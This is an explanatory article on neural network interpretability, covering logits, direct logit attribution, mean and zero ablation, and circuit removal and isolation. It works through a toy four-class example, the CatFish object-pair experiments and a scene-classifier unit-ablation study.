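# Logit inspection and global concept ablation: testing which concepts a network's class predictions depend on

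## What logits, concepts, ablation and circuits are

Logit inspection and global concept ablation are two methods for testing what a trained neural network bases its classifications on. They belong to interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained networks. Researchers can often show that a network's internal activity tracks some property of the input. For example, a certain pattern of numbers may appear whenever a photograph contains snow. This does not show whether the pattern influences the output. The network may label a photograph "wolf" because of the snow, or it may do so because of the shape of the ears, with the snow pattern having no effect.

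Logit inspection means reading the raw score the network gives each class, usually before and after a change to its internal activity. In global concept ablation, that change is deleting a concept's pattern everywhere it occurs. For example, the researcher deletes the snow pattern, runs the rest of the network and reads the scores again. If the "wolf" score drops and the "husky" score rises, the snow was part of the reason for "wolf". The terms come from work on both image classifiers and language models, and the same word sometimes means different things in each.

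### From an image to a list of scores

An image classifier passes an image through a series of layers, each of which computes a new set of numbers, its activations, from those of the layer before. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, studied a typical case, a network called ConvNeXt-Tiny that he had trained to sort photographs of aircraft into 70 families. Its last stage turns a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid with 768 numbers at each of the 49 positions. An averaging step merges the positions into one list of 768 numbers, and the classifier at the end turns that list into 70 scores, one for each family. These scores are the logits. For a class c,

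z_c = w_c · h + b_c

where h is the list of numbers that enters the final layer, w_c is an equally long list of weights for class c, and b_c is a constant. The dot means: multiply matching entries and add up the products. Language models end in the same way, with one logit for every word or word fragment in the vocabulary, so most of what follows applies to them too.

Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The softmax function converts them to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

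p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

The textbook chapter *Softmax Regression* gives the example of an image with logits of 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. Their exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, which add up to about 13.1, so the probabilities are 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10.

Adding 5 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because it multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. The difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The chicken logit is 1.2 higher than the cat logit, and exp(1.2) is about 3.3, so chicken is about 3.3 times as probable as cat. Researchers give such differences in nats, the unit of the natural logarithm. A fall in the chicken logit therefore means little by itself, because the probabilities don't change if an intervention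 lowers every other logit by the same amount.

For this reason researchers often report the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes. The network classifies an input correctly when the margin is positive and incorrectly when it is negative. Doubling every logit in a network doubles its margins without changing the ranking of the classes, so a drop of one nat may be large for one network and small for another.

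### Splitting a logit into contributions

Suppose that h is a sum of parts, h = a_1 + a_2 + … + a_n. The final layer only multiplies and adds, so the logit splits in the same way:

z_c = w_c · a_1 + w_c · a_2 + … + w_c · a_n + b_c

Direct logit attribution splits a logit into terms that sum to it exactly. Each term is the amount that one part of the network adds directly to the logit.

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) presented an early version for images in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. In their networks, a single layer follows the averaging over positions. A class score is then a double sum, over the units of the last convolutional layer and over positions in the image, and the sums can be taken in either order. Summing over units first gives a map of how much each position contributes to a class. For one photograph of a dome, the map for "dome" highlighted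 the round upper part of the building, while the map for "palace" highlighted the flat part below. Zhou and colleagues had to remove the extra layers from existing networks to get this structure, which lowered classification performance by 1–2% in most cases.

Transformers, the design behind current language models and many image models, can be analysed in the same way. Every component adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, and the final layer works on that total. The components are attention heads, which move information between positions in the input, and MLP blocks, which process each position separately. Before the final layer, the network rescales the total by an amount that depends on all the parts together. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026) uses the standard solution of holding the scale fixed at its value in the actual run, so that the contributions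 add up again. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, summed the contributions of all components in the language model Qwen3-4B and came within 0.045 nats of the model's own margin on average. Deleting a component, however, changes the scale and therefore the contribution of every component that remains.

The larger problem is that the split covers only the last step of the computation. Suppose an early part A adds nothing directly to the cat logit but switches on a later part B, which adds 5. Direct attribution assigns 5 to B and 0 to A, although deleting A would lower the logit by 5. Attribution can also overstate a part's effect. If A adds 5 and a later part takes A's output as input and cancels it with −5, attribution lists two strong contributions, but deleting A changes nothing because the cancellation disappears too.

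Both things happen in real networks. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) identified heads in a four-layer transformer that consistently erase what earlier heads have added. Gao and Gao's model shows the switching case. They gave it example sentences with invented labels such as foo and bar, then a new sentence to label. When they altered the prompt to push the answer toward the other label, the margin moved by 1.33 nats. Attention heads in the last six layers directly contributed 1.12 nats of this. The heads that fetch the matching label from the examples directly contributed only 0.36, and late MLP blocks pushed in the opposite direction. On another set of prompts, where the margin changed by 1.80 nats, copying the outputs of just twenty of the fetching heads from the altered run into the original run reproduced 1.08 nats of the change. Most of what these heads supply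 reaches the logits through later components, and direct attribution assigns the contribution to the last component in the path.

CLIP, a network that classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions of the classes, is a clearer example. Averaging out only the direct contributions of its MLP blocks understates how much its accuracy depends on them. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) replaced the direct contributions of all MLP blocks with their averages. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell by only one to three percentage points. In *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2024) instead averaged out the route from the MLP neurons of a single layer through later attention heads to the output, and accuracy fell to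 29.6%.

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) states that multiplying a component's output by the final weights gives an illusory reading of its meaning when the component acts mainly through other components. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes that finding these indirect effects requires an intervention.

### Concepts and how researchers find them

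A concept is a property a person can name, such as an object, a part, a texture or a sentiment, that some pattern of activity inside the network tracks. The simplest candidate is the activity of a single unit, meaning one neuron or one channel of a convolutional layer. A unit in an image network responds to a visual pattern, and often to several, within the part of the image that can influence it. Gandelsman and colleagues found CLIP neurons that represent unrelated things, such as ships and cars, so deleting such a neuron to remove "ship" also damages "car". Much recent work therefore looks for concepts as directions, which are weighted combinations of many units.

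A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations. If it can predict from one layer whether the image contains snow, then snow is what *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) calls "linearly decodable at that layer". The probe's weights give a direction for the concept. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) stress in *Causal Abstraction* that a probe's success does not guarantee that this direction plays any causal role in the network's behaviour. At the final layer, for example, moving h by an amount t along the direction u changes the difference between two logits by t times u · (w_c − w_k). If u is perpendicular to w_c − w_k for every pair of classes, the probe can still detect the concept, but moving h along u does not change any class probability.

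A sparse autoencoder (SAE) looks for directions without a list of concepts drawn up in advance. It is a small network trained to rewrite an activation vector x as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Sharma's version first computes 8,192 feature strengths from the 768 numbers at one image position,

s = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and then rebuilds the original as x̂ = W_dec s + b_dec. Training minimises the squared error between x̂ and x plus a small penalty on the average size of the strengths, so that most of them end up at or near zero. A person then looks at the image patches that activate a feature most strongly and gives it a name. To delete the feature, the researcher sets its strength to zero, rebuilds the activations and lets the network finish. The rebuilding is never perfect, though. Sharma's SAE reproduced 99.78% of the variance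 in the activations, and he still ran a control in which he rebuilt them without deleting anything, to separate the effect of the deletion from the effect of the rebuilding.

### Ablation

Deleting a feature in this way is an example of ablation, which means replacing part of a network's internal activity with a neutral value and running the rest of the network. Zero ablation replaces the activity with zero. Mean ablation replaces it with its average over a set of inputs, which removes the variation between inputs and keeps the constant part. Other methods substitute the activity from a different input, or subtract a single direction and leave the rest of the vector unchanged. The choice of method can change the result considerably.

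If a part a feeds only into the final layer, mean ablation, which replaces a with its mean ā, changes the logit of class c by w_c · (ā − a). This change averages to zero for every class over the inputs used to compute the mean. A table of average logits over the whole data set would therefore show no effect, even for a part that decides every prediction. The logits have to be examined input by input, or separately for images with and without the concept.

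Geiger and colleagues consider a concept successfully erased if the network gets worse in the way one would expect without that concept and otherwise behaves as before. They also point out that ablation can establish whether a network uses a concept, but does not describe how the network uses it.

Ablation can also understate how much a network uses what was removed. When Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated all the neurons in that same CLIP layer, accuracy fell only to 52.3%, compared with 29.6% when they mean-ablated only the neurons' effect through later attention heads. The fuller ablation did less damage because later parts of the network could respond to the change and make up for some of the loss. Researchers call this self-repair, and it is a good reason to distrust a small effect from a deletion in one place.

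### Removing a circuit and isolating one

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that is supposed to carry out one computation, such as detecting cars. Circuit removal deletes the circuit to test whether it is needed, while circuit isolation deletes everything else to test whether the circuit is enough on its own.

Papers use "pruning" both for removing all or part of a circuit and for removing everything outside it. Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, use "edge pruning" for cutting the paths between a circuit's first two layers and "circuit pruning" for setting its units to zero in all of its layers. Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery*, instead search for the smallest part of a network that performs a task about as well as the whole, and prune the rest. In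 the language model GPT-2, they cut 93.8% of the attention heads and kept 99.2% accuracy on a task where the model has to complete a war's end year with a number later than its start year.

Removal and isolation can give different answers about the same circuit, and both can be right. In a network with two copies of a cat detector, either copy is enough on its own, so neither is necessary. Gao and Gao's model shows some of this redundancy. Removing any one of the label-fetching heads reduced the margin by at most 0.09 nats, while removing twenty together reduced it by 0.74. When Gao and Gao kept 79 heads at the position where the model gives its answer and replaced the output of all others there, about 60% of the margin survived. With 189 heads, the margin was larger than in the intact model, because some of the heads outside the circuit had been reducing it. A circuit that recovers more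 than 100% of a behaviour therefore omits components that affect it, even if those components are unhelpful.

### What "global" covers

An ablation can be global with respect to the network, the input or the data, and may well be global in one respect and local in the others.

Within a network, ablations differ in how many layers and units they reach. An ablation is global in this sense if it deletes the concept at every layer where researchers have found it. Deleting "cat" at only one layer may have little effect if the next layer can recompute it from fur and whiskers, which the deletion left in place.

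A network keeps separate activations for each position in its input, where a position is a patch of an image or a word of a text. Sharma's local ablation deletes a feature at the one position where it is strongest, and his global ablation deletes it at all 49 positions. Both act on a single layer, and he ran them only on the fifty image patches that activate each feature most.

An explanation of a single prediction is local with respect to inputs. The L in LIME, a widely used method that fits a simple model to a network's behaviour near a single input, stands for "local" in this sense. A claim that a classifier relies on snow has to be tested on a whole set of images, and even then averaging can hide the effect. For example, each CLIP neuron that Gandelsman and colleagues examined had a significant effect through later attention heads on fewer than 2% of images.

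### A classifier with four classes

A small made-up classifier shows what the full list of logits adds. It is a smaller version of one that Rajaram and colleagues built, whose classes are pairs of objects. Its four classes are cat-hat, cat-shoe, car-hat and car-shoe. Each object the network detects adds 3 to the logit of every class that contains it. An image of a cat and a hat therefore gets logits of 6 for cat-hat, 3 for cat-shoe because of the cat, 3 for car-hat because of the hat, and 0 for car-shoe. The softmax gives cat-hat a probability of 0.91.

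| Intervention on a cat-hat image | cat-hat | cat-shoe | car-hat | car-shoe | Probability of cat-hat | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.91 | 3 |
| "Cat" removed | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| "Hat" removed | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| 3 subtracted from every logit | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 0.91 | 3 |

With "cat" removed, cat-hat and car-hat tie at 0.48 each, because the network still detects the hat but no longer has the information to distinguish the two classes. If it breaks ties at random, its accuracy on such images falls from 100% to 50%. Removing "hat" would cause a similar fall, and so could scrambling every second image beyond recognition. The rows for "cat" and "hat" have the same correct-class logit, probability, margin and accuracy. They differ only in which rival ties with the correct class, which is car-hat when "cat" is removed and cat-shoe when "hat"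 is removed. In the last row, the correct logit also falls by 3 but the classification does not change at all, so a lower correct logit does not by itself mean that the classification has changed.

Accuracy can also stay the same when an ablation has changed the logits. Suppose the ablation is incomplete and a detected cat still adds 1. The logits are then 4, 1, 3 and 0. Cat-hat still always has the highest logit, so accuracy stays at 100%, but its margin over car-hat has shrunk from 3 to 1 and the probability of car-hat has risen from 0.05 to 0.26. Mean ablation has a similar effect here. If half of the images contain a cat, the average contribution is 1.5, and cat-hat keeps a lead of 1.5 over car-hat.

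In this classifier the detectors feed directly into the logits, so direct attribution would have correctly predicted that removing "cat" lowers both cat-class logits by 3 and leaves the others unchanged. If the classifier instead had two cat detectors, and the cat classes received their 3 when either one fired, removing either detector alone would leave all four logits unchanged. A researcher who tested the detectors one at a time would report that the classifier doesn't use the concept "cat". Removing both at once would give the logits in the second row of the table.

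## Removing one object from a classifier of object pairs

The cat-hat classifier is a simplified version of a real one. Rajaram and colleagues trained a network to recognise pairs of objects, such as a sports car and a loafer. They then disabled the units that detect sports cars and looked at which classes the network predicted instead. They presented the experiment in 2023 at a workshop of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, and posted a preprint in April 2024.

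Methods for finding circuits are hard to check because nobody knows the right answer for an ordinary network. In *Achyuta Rajaram, Alan Bu, and Riya Tyagi Win Awards at Regeneron Science*, an article in his school newspaper, The Exonian, Rajaram described this as the most difficult part of the project. The team therefore built images from known objects. If the images in a class contain a sports car and a loafer, one can work out in advance which classes a network should confuse it with once the network no longer detects the sports car.

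### The CatFish images

The CatFish data set uses ten object categories from ImageNet: tabby cat, tench (a fish), sports car, hot pot, shopping cart, petri dish, pajama, loafer, joystick and guillotine. Of the 45 possible pairs, 20 serve as classes. To make an image, Rajaram and colleagues took one photograph from each of the two categories, shrank both to 100 × 100 pixels and placed them without overlap on a plain 300 × 300 background in ImageNet's average colour. They made 3,000 training images per class, 60,000 in all, and used different photographs to make another 150 per class for validation and testing.

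They then fine-tuned InceptionV1, a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs, by continuing its training on these images with their new classes. The result is Inception-CatFish.

The poster by Rajaram and colleagues lists all 20 classes. Every object belongs to at least two of them, and the loafer, pajama, joystick and shopping cart belong to five each. No single object is therefore enough to identify a class. As in the cat-hat example, removing one object should leave a tie among the classes that contain the other, provided the network has no leaning toward any of them. The class list determines how many classes tie and what share of the probability each should get:

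| Image | Object removed | Classes that should tie | Share of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| sportscar-loafer | sports car | loafer with sports car, pajama, shopping cart, hot pot or petri dish | 1/5 |
| tabby-pajama | tabby | pajama with tabby, tench, loafer, joystick or shopping cart | 1/5 |
| tabby-joystick | tabby | joystick with tabby, sports car, shopping cart, pajama or guillotine | 1/5 |
| tabby-hotpot | tabby | hot pot with tabby, tench, sports car or loafer | 1/4 |
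| tabby-petridish | tabby | petri dish with tabby or loafer | 1/2 |

The network could instead have learned a template for each whole pair, with no separate detector for tabbies. Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023), in *Break It Down*, used ablation to distinguish these two possibilities. They trained networks to find the odd one out among four images, where the other three each showed one shape inside another and touching it. If a network computes "inside" and "touching" in separate parts, removing one part should damage only the cases that depend on it. If the network has learned only the combination, the removal should damage those cases and the others equally. Lepori and colleagues found that many networks had substantially separate parts, although most did not divide the task perfectly.

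Success on CatFish was not guaranteed, because an earlier experiment had produced a less encouraging result. In *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, Lovering and Pavlick (2022) used 18 classes of drawings, each of which combined a layout, a shape and a clean or fuzzy outline. They deleted one of these ingredients from the network's internal representation. To pass, the network's accuracy had to fall to chance on the classes that contained the ingredient and stay the same on the others. Their networks failed, even though linear probes could read the ingredients from the same representation. They may have failed partly because the deletion removed only the most prominent direction for each ingredient.

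### Finding the units for one object

To find the units for "tabby", Rajaram and colleagues made 25 images that each contained two tabby photographs and no other object. No CatFish class has images like these. They gave the images to their search method, Cross-Layer Attribution, which selects a fixed number of units, k, in each of several successive layers (the last three for CatFish). A unit here is a channel, which applies the same filter at every position in the image, producing a map of activations.

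The method scores every pair of units in neighbouring layers. For unit m in one layer and unit n in the next, the score on one image is

score(m, n) = |a_m| × ∂‖a_n‖ / ∂a_m

where a_m is the activation of m, and ‖a_n‖ is the overall strength of n's map, the square root of the sum of its squared values. The derivative measures how much n would strengthen if a_m increased slightly. A unit with an activation of 10 and a derivative of 0.01 scores 0.1, while a unit with an activation of 2 and a derivative of 0.5 scores 1. The method therefore prefers a moderately active unit that affects the next layer to a very active one that does not.

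Averaging the scores over the 25 images gives an attribution matrix for each pair of neighbouring layers, with a row for every unit in the earlier layer and a column for every unit in the later one. The search then runs as follows:

1. In the first layer, choose the k units with the highest total scores toward the whole of the next layer.
2. In each later layer, choose the k units with the highest total scores from the units already chosen in the layer before.
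3. Work back from the last layer to the first, choosing each layer's units again by their scores toward the chosen units in the layer after.
4. Work forward again as in step 2, and alternate steps 3 and 4 until the selection stops changing.

The choice in step 1 favours units that influence the next layer in general. The backward pass can drop such a unit if it has little effect on the units the search has since selected for tabbies.

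Circuits of successive sizes, such as 50 and 55 units per layer, differed little, even though the search runs from scratch for every k. Rajaram and colleagues compared them by intersection over union, the number of units in both circuits divided by the number in at least one, and found that it never fell below 0.85.

The formula takes the absolute value of the activation but keeps the sign of the derivative, so a unit that suppresses the next layer gets a negative score. Because the search picks the highest totals, it tends to leave out such units, although suppression can be part of how a network recognises something.

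Scores between neighbouring layers can also miss effects that build up over several layers. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, studied a small network trained on handwritten digits. One unit in its first hidden layer was highly active on images of a 3 but contributed little to the logit for 3. They examined all 16,384 paths from this unit through the next two layers. The positive and negative contributions were each about as large as when the unit strongly raised or lowered a logit, but they almost cancelled. A search that scores one pair of layers at a time could rank such a unit highly because of its strong effect on the next layer.

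### Two ways to cut the circuit

Rajaram and colleagues define two interventions. Edge pruning cuts the connections between the circuit's units in its first two layers:

1. Run the image through the network normally and save the activations of both layers.
2. Set the circuit's units in the first layer to zero and compute the second layer from the result.
3. In the second layer, restore the saved value of every unit outside the circuit.
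4. Run the rest of the network.

After step 3, only the circuit's units in the second layer differ from the normal run. They no longer receive input from the circuit's units in the first layer, but they still receive input from every other unit in that layer.

A single cut of this kind can remove a concept from the output because the main blocks of InceptionV1 form a chain, so everything the later blocks receive about the image passes through the circuit's second layer. If the later blocks rely on the circuit's units in that layer to detect a tabby, and those units depend on the circuit's first layer, then the cut removes the information required to detect one. The concept may still survive, either because later layers recompute "tabby" from traces of fur or whiskers in the restored units or because the search missed some tabby units. If the concept disappears from the output, the network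 was not relying much on those traces.

Circuit pruning, which Rajaram and colleagues describe as the more aggressive method, sets the circuit's units to zero in every layer that contains them and restores all other units in those layers to their saved values. In the published algorithm, the restoring step cancels the effect of the earlier zeros, because each of these layers ends up with zeros inside the circuit and saved values outside it, whatever happened in the layer before. In a network whose layers form a chain, this has the same result as zeroing the circuit's units in its last layer only. Circuit pruning can still do more damage than edge pruning, because it sets those units to zero, while edge pruning only removes part of the input to some units.

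So neither method is global across layers, although readers might expect circuit pruning to be from its name. Both are global across positions, since they affect a channel everywhere in the image. Rajaram and colleagues applied edge pruning to images from all 20 classes. They used edge pruning for the CatFish tests and circuit pruning for the same paper's experiment on written words that mislead CLIP.

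### Accuracy with and without the object

For each object, Rajaram and colleagues split the 20 classes into those that contain it and those that do not. For "tabby", these groups have 4 and 16 classes. They applied edge pruning with circuits of different sizes and compared four ways of choosing the units: Cross-Layer Attribution, the highest activations on the example images, the largest weights, and random choice.

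Ablating random units or high-weight units had a negligible effect on accuracy for the classes that contained the object. Ablating high-activation units lowered that accuracy significantly, and ablating the units chosen by Cross-Layer Attribution lowered it much more. The poor result for weights makes sense because a weight is the same for every image, and even a large weight has no effect on a tabby image if its input unit is inactive.

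The comparison with high-activation units is more informative, because both methods select units that respond to the object. The two sets overlapped little, so many of the units that responded most strongly to tabbies were not the ones whose removal hurt the tabby classes most. This is direct evidence, in a network whose classes are made up of known objects, that strong activity is a poor guide to what a prediction depends on.

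Accuracy rose slightly for both methods on the classes without the object. Rajaram and colleagues attribute this to the loss of some wrong answers. For example, if the network sometimes mistook a pajama-joystick image for tabby-pajama, it would do so less often after losing "tabby". The cut is also unlikely to have simply damaged the network as a whole, because that would have lowered accuracy on these classes too.

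If the removal were complete and the network broke ties at random, the shares in the table above would give an average accuracy of 29% on the four tabby classes, compared with 5% for guessing among all 20. A result far below 29% would mean the removal had some effect other than erasing information about the tabby. For example, it might have biased the network against every tabby class.

### Where the probability goes

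Rajaram and colleagues also compared the logits of all 20 classes before and after edge pruning. After they cut the sports-car circuit, the network assigned roughly equal probability to every class that contains a loafer when shown images of a sports car and a loafer. The class list has five such classes, so an exactly even split would give each about 0.2. The same pattern generally held when they removed the other objects.

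This matches the first row of the table of expected shares. If the cut had erased the whole image, the probability would have spread over all 20 classes, at about 0.05 each. If the network had stored sportscar-loafer as a single template, we would have no reason to expect the probabilities of pajama-loafer and hotpot-loafer to rise together. Accuracy alone would not have ruled out either case.

If the removal had been incomplete, sportscar-loafer would still have had a higher logit than the other four classes. The logits were only "roughly equal", so a small difference may remain. Its size is uncertain because Rajaram and colleagues show the logits only as a plot.

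An average over images also cannot show whether the network assigns about 0.2 to each loafer class on every image, or strongly favours one loafer class on each image but not always the same one. In the second case, something in the image, such as the colour of the car, would still be influencing the answer. Margins for individual images would distinguish the two cases.

To study how the network combines two objects, Rajaram and colleagues also ran Cross-Layer Attribution on 25 images from a two-object class, such as tabby-pajama. The resulting circuit overlapped heavily with the combined units of the separate tabby and pajama circuits. The circuits for tabby-pajama and tabby-joystick shared five units across three layers, and the images that activated these units most strongly showed tabbies. This fits the idea that the network builds each class from reusable object detectors. It is weaker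 evidence than the ablation, because it shows only that the same search selects many of the same units, and the input includes tabby images each time.

### Removing "tabby" gradually

The researcher chooses the size of the circuit, and the method doesn't indicate which size is right. Rajaram and colleagues therefore removed tabby circuits of different sizes and recorded the scores of the classes that contain a tabby. As the removed circuit grew, the probability of the correct class fell gradually.

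A gradual fall suggests that the network's evidence for a tabby is spread over many units. Removing only a small circuit may therefore shrink the correct class's lead without changing accuracy, as in the cat-hat example.

Making k larger does not solve the problem, because ablating a circuit with enough units also removes things other than the tabby. CatFish has a natural stopping point, where the correct class's logit has fallen to the level of the other classes that share its second object. If it falls further, the intervention is acting as evidence against the tabby classes. Most data sets have no such reference point, because their classes do not share known parts.

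### The car circuit in the original network

Cross-Layer Attribution also had to work on a network not trained on artificial pairs. One circuit in the original InceptionV1 was available for comparison, which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) had found by hand in *Zoom In*. Its central unit, in layer mixed4c, detects cars from windows in the upper part of its field of view and wheels in the lower part. The unit's largest weights connect it to three units in the previous layer, which respond to wheels, windows and car bodies.

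Rajaram and colleagues ran their search over layers mixed4b, mixed4c and mixed4d with k = 5, using 100 ImageNet photographs of cabs, minivans, pickups and sports cars. The resulting 15 units included all four from the hand-made circuit, and the other 11 also responded to cars. This check is useful but limited, because the hand-made circuit was itself a selection. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) ask what justifies keeping three of the connections into the car unit and ignoring the rest.

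Rajaram and colleagues ran the network on sports-car photographs and replaced the activity along every path in the circuit with activity from a randomly chosen photograph of a banana. They measured the change in the output probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. Replacing activity in the circuit from Cross-Layer Attribution changed the output more than doing so in circuits chosen by weights, by attribution from the car classes, or at random.

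This result is less informative than the CatFish logits because the divergence can be large whether the probability moved to another kind of car, to bananas, or to no class in particular. The replacement activity also adds information from the banana photograph while removing information about the car, and the measurement does not separate the two effects.

The original network, like CLIP, has units that respond to unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found that the layer after the car detector has no equally clean car unit and instead spreads the car signal over several units that mainly detect dogs. Another unit, in mixed4e, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. CatFish contains both tabbies and sports cars, so if a unit like this remained after fine-tuning, zeroing it to remove "tabby" could also weaken "sports car". The slight rise in accuracy on classes without the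 removed object is evidence against widespread damage of this kind, but it is an average over many classes, and only four of the 16 classes without a tabby contain a sports car.

### Later tests and criticism

Later work has examined the search method more closely than it has examined the CatFish result. In *Granular Concept Circuits*, Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) compared the method with their own on the last block of ResNet-50, another widely used image network. They removed connections from the highest-ranked down, and in a separate test added them in the same order. The method of Rajaram and colleagues gave slightly steeper curves, which means it was somewhat better at ranking influential connections near the top. This is fairly strong support because it comes from the developers of a rival method.

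Kwon and colleagues object that the method produces a single circuit tied to a class, but a person might want to know about several concepts in the same picture. Their own method finds 17 circuits for one photograph of a scoreboard, including circuits for the sky, flags and a clock. Any tie to a class comes from the example images, because the Cross-Layer Attribution algorithm does not use class scores. But the algorithm merges everything those images have in common, so the "tabby" circuit may combine units for stripes, ears and fur. The CatFish test cannot show which of these the network needs.

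The dependence on examples is a broader problem. Rajaram and colleagues list the need for a well-defined set of images as a limitation of their method. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) argue that with existing methods, including this one, swapping a few examples for others that show the same thing can change the circuit. To fix this, they run a search 1,000 times, leaving out each example with a probability of 0.6 in each run, and keep only the units that the search selects in more than 95% of runs. With these settings, they can guarantee with 99.9% confidence that adding, removing or replacing any one example would not change the circuit.

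Anani and colleagues tested this by circuit isolation on ResNet-101, a larger network of the same type. The stable circuits reached 95% accuracy on their own class with about 34% of the channels, while ordinary circuits reached at most 83%, with 70% of the channels. For the class "digital watch", the units that dropped out responded mostly to hands, wrists and other things that often appear with watches. The ordinary circuits came from simple rankings of channels, not from Cross-Layer Attribution, so these figures don't measure how unstable the CatFish circuits are. But they are a reason to repeat the CatFish search with different sets of 25 images and check whether the logits still split evenly.

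Another limitation of Cross-Layer Attribution is that it always selects the same number of units in each layer, although a network might use three units for tabbies in one layer and 40 in the next. It also keeps every connection between the selected units. *Seeing Through Circuits* (Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues, 2026) criticises vision research in general for selecting units but not connections, which shows what information is present but not how it travels. The paper's alternative, for vision transformers, tests connections one at a time. It replaces activity with the activity from a copy of the image in which software has painted over the object, rather than with zeros. Testing connections separately could help with units that have several meanings, because a researcher could cut the connections that carry "cat" and leave those that carry "car".

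Zero may also be the wrong value for channels that respond to the absence of something. *What is Missing?* (2026) reports that channels important for one ImageNet class often respond both to the presence of that class's features and to the absence of features from similar classes. Setting such a channel to zero removes evidence for its own class, but it may also signal that a similar class is present. CatFish reduces this risk because Rajaram and colleagues chose objects that differ clearly in meaning. The risk would be greater in a classifier with a hundred dog breeds.

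The artificial images also make the experiment easier to interpret. A plain background separates the two photographs, so nothing around the loafer suggests a sports car. In an ordinary photograph, the rest of the scene can supply the missing information. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) describes an experiment that replaced the pixels of particular concepts, such as the sea and the freight in pictures of ships. The networks still classified 96% of the altered images correctly, and their internal representations still contained the replaced concepts, which the networks had apparently inferred from context.

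CatFish does not remove context entirely, because each of its small pictures is a complete ImageNet photograph. A sports car may still come with a road, and the units that Rajaram and colleagues removed may detect the road as well as the car. Either one is enough to identify the sports-car photograph in CatFish, so finding out which the network uses would require testing it on images that show each without the other.

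## Removing units from a scene classifier

A network might recognise a ski resort in a photograph by its snow, slopes, trees or chalets, or some combination of them, and nobody knows in advance which it uses. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) investigated this by switching off units in VGG-16, a network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. It has 13 convolutional layers in sequence, then three layers that turn their output into logits. It learned from 1.8 million photographs labelled with their scenes but not the objects in them.

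### Matching units to concepts

Bau and colleagues first gave each unit a name. In the last convolutional layer, which has 512 units, the procedure was:

1. Find the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 1% of positions, counted over all images.
2. Use a separate network to mark where each of 1,825 concepts appears in the same images.
3. For each concept, calculate the intersection over union between the positions where the unit exceeds its level and the positions where the concept is present.
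4. Label the unit with the concept that has the highest ratio.

The units in this layer matched 51 kinds of object, 22 object parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Unit 150 matched airplanes with a ratio of 9.0%. The 1% rule limits how high this ratio can be. If a concept covers 10% of all positions, even a perfect detector for it cannot score above 10%. As a second check, Bau and colleagues used the unit's peak activation to separate airplanes from other objects in ImageNet. It was right 85.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

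### The ski-resort result

A match shows only that a unit is active where the concept appears. To test whether the network uses the unit, Bau and colleagues set one unit at a time to zero at every position, without retraining, and measured how well the network still distinguished ski resorts from other scenes. The four units whose removal reduced performance the most matched snow, mountains, houses and trees.

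They then removed whole groups of units. They ranked the units on training images and measured the damage on different images, so it cannot come from quirks of the images used for the ranking.

| Units left in the last convolutional layer | Ski resort or not (chance 50%) | All 365 classes (chance 0.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| All except the 4 most important | 64.0% | – |
| All except the 20 most important | 53.5% | 52.6% |
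| Only the 20 most important | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The two columns have different chance levels because they come from different tasks. The ski-resort test is a yes-or-no question that gives equal weight to ski resorts and to all other scenes. A network that never answers "ski resort" gets every other scene right and every ski resort wrong, so it scores 50%. In the other test, the network picks one of 365 labels, so a random guess is right 0.27% of the time. The 53.5% in the middle column is therefore close to chance, while the 52.6% beside it is close to the intact network's accuracy.

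Taking out the 20 units (a removal test) shows that the network needs them to recognise ski resorts, and keeping only those 20 (an isolation test) shows that they are nearly enough. The removal test also rules out a full second set of ski-resort units among the other 492, because accuracy would have stayed high if there were one. The pattern held across the 365 classes. Removing the 20 most important units for a class reduced accuracy on it to 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 reduced it by an average of 3.6 percentage points.

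Removing the 20 units also reduces accuracy on classes other than ski resorts, even though the drop over all classes is small. The validation set has 36,500 images, 100 per class, so a fall of 0.7 points means that the network misclassified about 250 more images than before. At most 100 of these can be ski resorts, so the rest must belong to other classes. The damage looks negligible only because it is averaged over all 365 classes.

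The experiment removes units from only one layer. Later layers cannot recover "snow" from an earlier layer, because VGG-16's layers are connected in sequence, as InceptionV1's main blocks are, with no connections that skip a layer. They could still recover it from the remaining units, because several units often match the same concept.

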